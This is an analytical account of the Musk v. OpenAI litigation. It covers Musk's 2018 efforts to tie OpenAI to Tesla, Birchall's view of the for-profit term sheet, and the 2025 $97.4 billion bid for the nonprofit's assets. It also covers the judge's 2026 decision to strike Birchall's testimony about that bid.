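On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to the other three founders, copying Zilis, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" (Exhibit 749). He saw only two ways forward: a major expansion of OpenAI, funded by more donations, and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired for Tesla, had suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right. According to Briefs, Zilis testified that Musk at one point offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board to bring OpenAI into Tesla.

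The others declined. Musk left the board on 20 February and agreed to keep donating and advising. That month he told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI while Tesla tried to recruit three or four of its people (Exhibit 761).

None of the exhibits that The Verge catalogued ties Birchall to the Tesla proposal or the resignation, although the name of one person copied on the January e-mail is hidden in the version OpenAI published. His messages from the following winter concern the office building. In January 2019, for example, he and Musk discussed how much to pay OpenAI for expenses it had shared there with Neuralink, and Musk offered $250,000 for 2017 and $1 million for 2018 (Exhibit 857).

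On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet that summarised the terms for investing in OpenAI's planned for-profit. Zilis forwarded it to Birchall the same day. It included a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Birchall called the arrangement a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted the story of a noble cause pursued without regard to money. He also asked whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat.

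Birchall's reply shows that Musk's closest financial aide recognised the venture in the term sheet as a for-profit more than five years before Musk first sued, but it does not show that Musk recognised this too. Birchall testified that he never talked to Musk about the term sheet, as Courthouse News reported, and Musk admitted that he had not read all of its four pages. OpenAI could prove without Birchall that Musk had received the document, because Altman had e-mailed it to him directly. The reply also helps Musk somewhat, because it shows that Birchall saw in 2018 the same conflict between profit and charity that Musk later sued over.

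### The two sides' readings

OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit with himself as chief executive and majority owner, withheld money to get it, and left when the others refused. Musk testified that he ended his donations because he was losing faith in OpenAI's direction. He also said that a for-profit breaks no promise if it serves the nonprofit, and described the proposed company as a "subsidiary". According to Quartz (2026), he said Altman had given him assurances at the time.

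The documents give OpenAI the better case for the period up to 20 September. Birchall described a conditional pause, which a donor who had simply lost faith would be unlikely to impose. "Subsidiary" is also a poor description of a company in which Musk would hold 51.20 percent and appoint most of the first board, because a nonprofit could hardly control it. From 20 September the documents favour Musk more. He withdrew his terms, the others told him they were content with the nonprofit, and Brockman privately worried about being honest with him.

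Birchall could speak first-hand about the payment he held, the instruction he got from Musk, the cap table he sent, his reaction to the term sheet and, if OpenAI is right, the company he registered. He had no first-hand knowledge of what the founders promised each other on calls he did not join. After the trial, Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that only Musk had testified that Altman and Brockman made false promises in 2017 and 2018, and that every other witness who addressed the point contradicted him, including those Musk had called. Musk called Birchall, but the court reports do not show Birchall addressing those promises, so his reported testimony neither supports nor contradicts Musk on this point.

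## What did Birchall say about the 2025 bid, and why was it struck?

At the end of his direct examination on 30 April 2026, Birchall told the jury why Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets in 2025. The next day the judge said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it.

### The offer

Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers in the suit against OpenAI, submitted the bid on 10 February 2025 in a letter of intent to OpenAI's board. The letter, which OpenAI described in its April 2025 counterclaims, offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. Those assets included control of the for-profit company and the right to any profits left after investors and employees received their capped returns. The bidders were xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy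 Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC and others whom OpenAI could not identify.

Six days earlier, Gonzalez Rogers had heard Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI's planned restructuring. She did not rule until March, when she refused the request. According to OpenAI, Musk's counsel gave the letter to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board, and announced that the group would match or exceed any higher bid. On 13 February Axios reported that Musk would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The board unanimously rejected the offer the next day.

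### Why a price mattered

OpenAI was considering turning its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for shares in the new company, so its stake would depend on what that interest was worth. If the new company was worth $200 billion, for example, a fair exchange would give the nonprofit a fifth of the shares for an interest worth $40 billion, or almost half for one worth $97.4 billion. Investors and employees would own the rest, so they stood to gain from a low valuation of the nonprofit's interest.

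Musk had already written to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were discussing the restructuring with OpenAI, and asked them to make OpenAI auction the nonprofit's assets. A public offer would give them an outside figure to compare with OpenAI's own valuation. The comparison would be rough, because Musk's group was bidding for everything the nonprofit owned, including control of the company, while the restructuring required valuing only the nonprofit's economic interest.

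### OpenAI's claim that the bid was a sham

On 9 April 2025 OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI for unfair competition and for interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It alleged that Musk never meant to buy the assets and made the bid to frighten investors, complicate the valuation and tie up the board. It asked for restitution, damages and an injunction.

OpenAI pointed out that the letter came with no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. The bidders had written that their price was based partly on OpenAI's financial projections, which OpenAI said it had never published or given them. Its best evidence was a CNBC interview with Ron Baron, one of the investors. By OpenAI's account, Baron admitted that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. He also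 suggested that the aim was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in an Iain Banks novel, but this allegation is much weaker because the only support OpenAI cited was a newspaper column.

Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, reported that on 12 August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* quotes her as writing that it was enough "to allege that the bid was a sham and designed to mislead", since OpenAI had also alleged harm to its business. In the same ruling she complained about the "gamesmanship of both sides".

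She also rejected a defence based on the litigation privilege, which protects people from liability for statements connected to a lawsuit. She found that promoting the bid to the media was too far removed from arguing a case in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

The 2026 jury decided only Musk's claims, so its verdict did not resolve the counterclaims. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by late May, Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and preparing for a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. It is unclear whether OpenAI will pursue its counterclaims in that phase.

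### Limits on the evidence before trial

Musk's lawyers had asked Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all documents and testimony about the bid, xAI's business and its chatbot, Grok. She ruled on 25 March 2026 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She allowed evidence about xAI's corporate structure and its competition with OpenAI, because Musk's credibility and financial incentives were at issue, but said she would not permit a "mini-trial" about xAI. She also rejected Musk's grounds for excluding the deposition testimony and exhibits attached to his motion. She did not rule separately on the bid, so the order did not bar evidence about it or clearly allow it.

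The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* reports a stricter limit, with "all discovery into the xAI bid" blocked before the trial. It doesn't say who blocked it or how. Both accounts can be right, because discovery is the gathering of evidence from the other side, while the March order covered what the jury could hear.

The Verge could also have been referring to what happened at the depositions. It reports that Steven Molo, another of Musk's lawyers, objected several times to questions about the deal, arguing that the answers would reveal privileged communications. Its description of Molo as "defending Musk during the deposition" could mean Musk's deposition or Birchall's. Birchall's seems more likely, since the objections came up while the judge was questioning him about the bid.

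Another part of the pretrial order affected how fair Birchall's testimony was to OpenAI. At Musk's request, Gonzalez Rogers had barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury what the attorneys general decided about the restructuring, because nobody from either office would be in court to face cross-examination. Neither attorney general had objected to the restructuring. However, if one side "opens the door" by raising a subject she had restricted, the other can ask her to reconsider, but only without the jury present.

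### The questioning on 30 April

As Birchall's direct examination was ending, one of Musk's lawyers passed a note to the colleague questioning Birchall. The colleague then asked him whether he was familiar with xAI's bid.

Birchall answered that a lawyer working with Musk's side had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit got proper value for its assets. As Birchall understood it, Altman was negotiating "on both sides of the table" and trying to discount those assets. Birchall said "we" made the offer to "create a market bid" that the attorney general would have to consider.

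OpenAI's lawyers objected, and Gonzalez Rogers struck the answer for lack of foundation because Musk's side had not shown how Birchall knew any of this. Musk's lawyer then tried to lay that foundation with shorter questions, and Birchall ended by repeating that Altman had been on both sides of the table.

His complaint had some basis, because Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board. But the board had nine other members when OpenAI filed its counterclaims, so Altman could not have set the price alone. The testimony also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Jurors had heard that the bid was meant to help a public official protect a charity, and unless the judge reconsidered her March order, OpenAI's witnesses could not tell them that the official had not objected to the restructuring.

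On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson asked Birchall how much of his account of the bid came from anyone other than lawyers, and Birchall said he would have a hard time untangling that. The Verge (2026) reported in its live log that Birchall said he had no first-hand knowledge of the bid. Wilson then moved to strike everything Birchall had said about it, but the lawyers would not discuss the grounds in front of the jury. Gonzalez Rogers let the jurors go early and began questioning Birchall herself.

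| Subject | Birchall's answer to the judge |
|---|---|
| Talks with Musk, Zilis or other principals | He did not remember discussing the bid with any of them |
| Timing of the letter | He took no part in discussions with Musk about when to send it |
| Recruiting investors | He called each one to ask about joining Musk, then passed them on to lawyers |
| Why they would join | Musk's side had longstanding relationships with them |
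| The price | He gave investors only the total, which came from the legal team and not from Musk; he did not remember who chose it |
| Analysis behind the price | He could not recall any by anyone except Toberoff |
| Toberoff's other clients | He had not been aware that Toberoff represented some of the other bidders |
| Inside information | As far as he knew, nobody had documents from inside OpenAI |

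Gonzalez Rogers said she was struggling to see how Birchall could have raised that much money and not recall the conversations "even in a general sense". When he mentioned the longstanding relationships, she said he must have been very convincing to the investors and added, "You're not very convincing today." She also told Musk's lawyers to stop coaching him.

Her doubts were reasonable, because the calls were only about fourteen months old and the sum was enormous. Still, Birchall's account of short calls with a single figure fits OpenAI's claim that Baron admitted on television to doing little work on the bid. If the group came together that way, Birchall may have had little to remember. But calls that brief also support OpenAI's claim that nobody had worked out how to pay for the purchase.

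### Who raised the subject?

Gonzalez Rogers then asked who had passed the note. After a silence, one lawyer said he had passed it but a junior lawyer had written it. She asked who that was. After another silence, Toberoff, who is not a junior lawyer, stood up and took responsibility. He told her he had thought the question was appropriate, and she replied, "Sounds like you wanted to open the door, then."

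Law360's first report, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026), gives a different cause. Atkins wrote that Musk's lawyers had "inadvertently opened the door" by failing to object to a document during Musk's cross-examination, which had ended earlier that day.

However, Atkins's report the next day, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty* (2026), supports The Verge's account. Atkins reports that the judge criticised Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about the bid and for being slow to acknowledge his role. So the note almost certainly led to Birchall's testimony.

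Both accounts could be true if a document about the bid was admitted into evidence during Musk's testimony and Toberoff wanted Birchall to present it more favourably. That would explain why Toberoff thought the question appropriate, but neither Atkins nor The Verge reports that this was his reason. The court's audio stream began only on 4 May, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), so it did not carry Birchall's testimony. The official transcript would show whether such a document was admitted.

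### "Strictly a business deal"

The judge also asked Birchall whether a lawyer had told him that the bid was part of the litigation. He said no and that it was strictly a business deal.

This was a problem for Musk's lawyers because of the objections they had made at the deposition. Attorney–client privilege protects only confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Any advice Toberoff gave Birchall about the legal risks of a bid would normally be privileged, even though the bid was a business matter. The privilege claim is much weaker for advice about what price to quote to investors, which a banker could have given. Birchall said that the price came from the legal team and that he knew of no analysis by anyone except Toberoff, so at least some of what he learned from the lawyers seems to have been business advice.

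The testimony also raised a fairness problem, because a party generally can't use privilege to block questions about a subject before trial and then present its own version to the jury. If the objections were made at Birchall's deposition, OpenAI had lost its chance to test his explanation in advance, and the judge had to test it herself in an afternoon.

If Birchall had instead said that the bid was part of the litigation, he would have strengthened the claim to privilege but supported OpenAI's allegation that Musk was using the bid as a weapon. His actual answer also fits badly with the litigation privilege defence that the judge had rejected in August 2025, because that defence depends on a connection between the bid and the lawsuit.

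### The ruling of 1 May

On Friday 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers said she would strike Birchall's testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*). Lopatto and Field reported it as struck the following week, probably because testimony was not due to resume until Monday.

Under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness may testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence for the jury to find that he has personal knowledge of it, which in practice means that he saw, heard or did it himself. Birchall had personal knowledge of his calls to investors, and he could probably have answered if Musk's lawyers had asked only about those. But they asked about the bid in general, and he explained why the group had made it and what Altman was trying to do in the restructuring. He did not remember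 discussing the bid with Musk, and he could not separate what he knew himself from what lawyers had told him. His account of the bid's purpose was therefore second-hand, or at least nobody could show that he had personal knowledge of it.

Someone who recruits investors for a bid would normally know its purpose, and Birchall had also been xAI's corporate secretary. He might have met the rule, which does not require much, if he had remembered his conversations better. He would then have faced a hearsay objection, because a witness generally cannot repeat what other people told him to prove that it was true. Musk could have explained his own reasons without facing either problem.

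Striking the testimony was a fairly mild remedy. The Verge had speculated that the judge might allow more discovery into the bid, which could have exposed Musk's communications with Toberoff. Instead, Musk could no longer use Birchall's explanation of the bid, which his side had little right to present, and OpenAI no longer had to answer it.

### What the bid was for

The ruling addressed whether Birchall could testify about the bid's purpose, not whether his explanation was true. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide that question in August 2025 either, when she assumed OpenAI's allegations were true in order to test them.

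In both Birchall's account and OpenAI's, the bid's main purpose was to influence the price in somebody else's transaction. Birchall said it was meant to set a price that the attorney general would have to take into account. OpenAI alleged that Musk was trying to artificially raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. They disagree about whether the higher price was right and whether the bidders were ready to pay it.

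Whether the bidders were ready to pay matters more for the counterclaims, because OpenAI's fraud theory is that Musk misled the public into thinking he wanted to buy the assets. An offer meant to correct a low valuation is still genuine if the bidder is willing to buy at the higher price. But if the group never intended to complete the purchase, $97.4 billion was not a market price, even if Musk sincerely believed that OpenAI was undervaluing the charity's assets. Birchall's answers give little help because he left the financial details to the lawyers. The reported offer to withdraw if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan suggests that stopping the restructuring mattered more to Musk than owning the assets, but he could still have been prepared to buy them if OpenAI went ahead.
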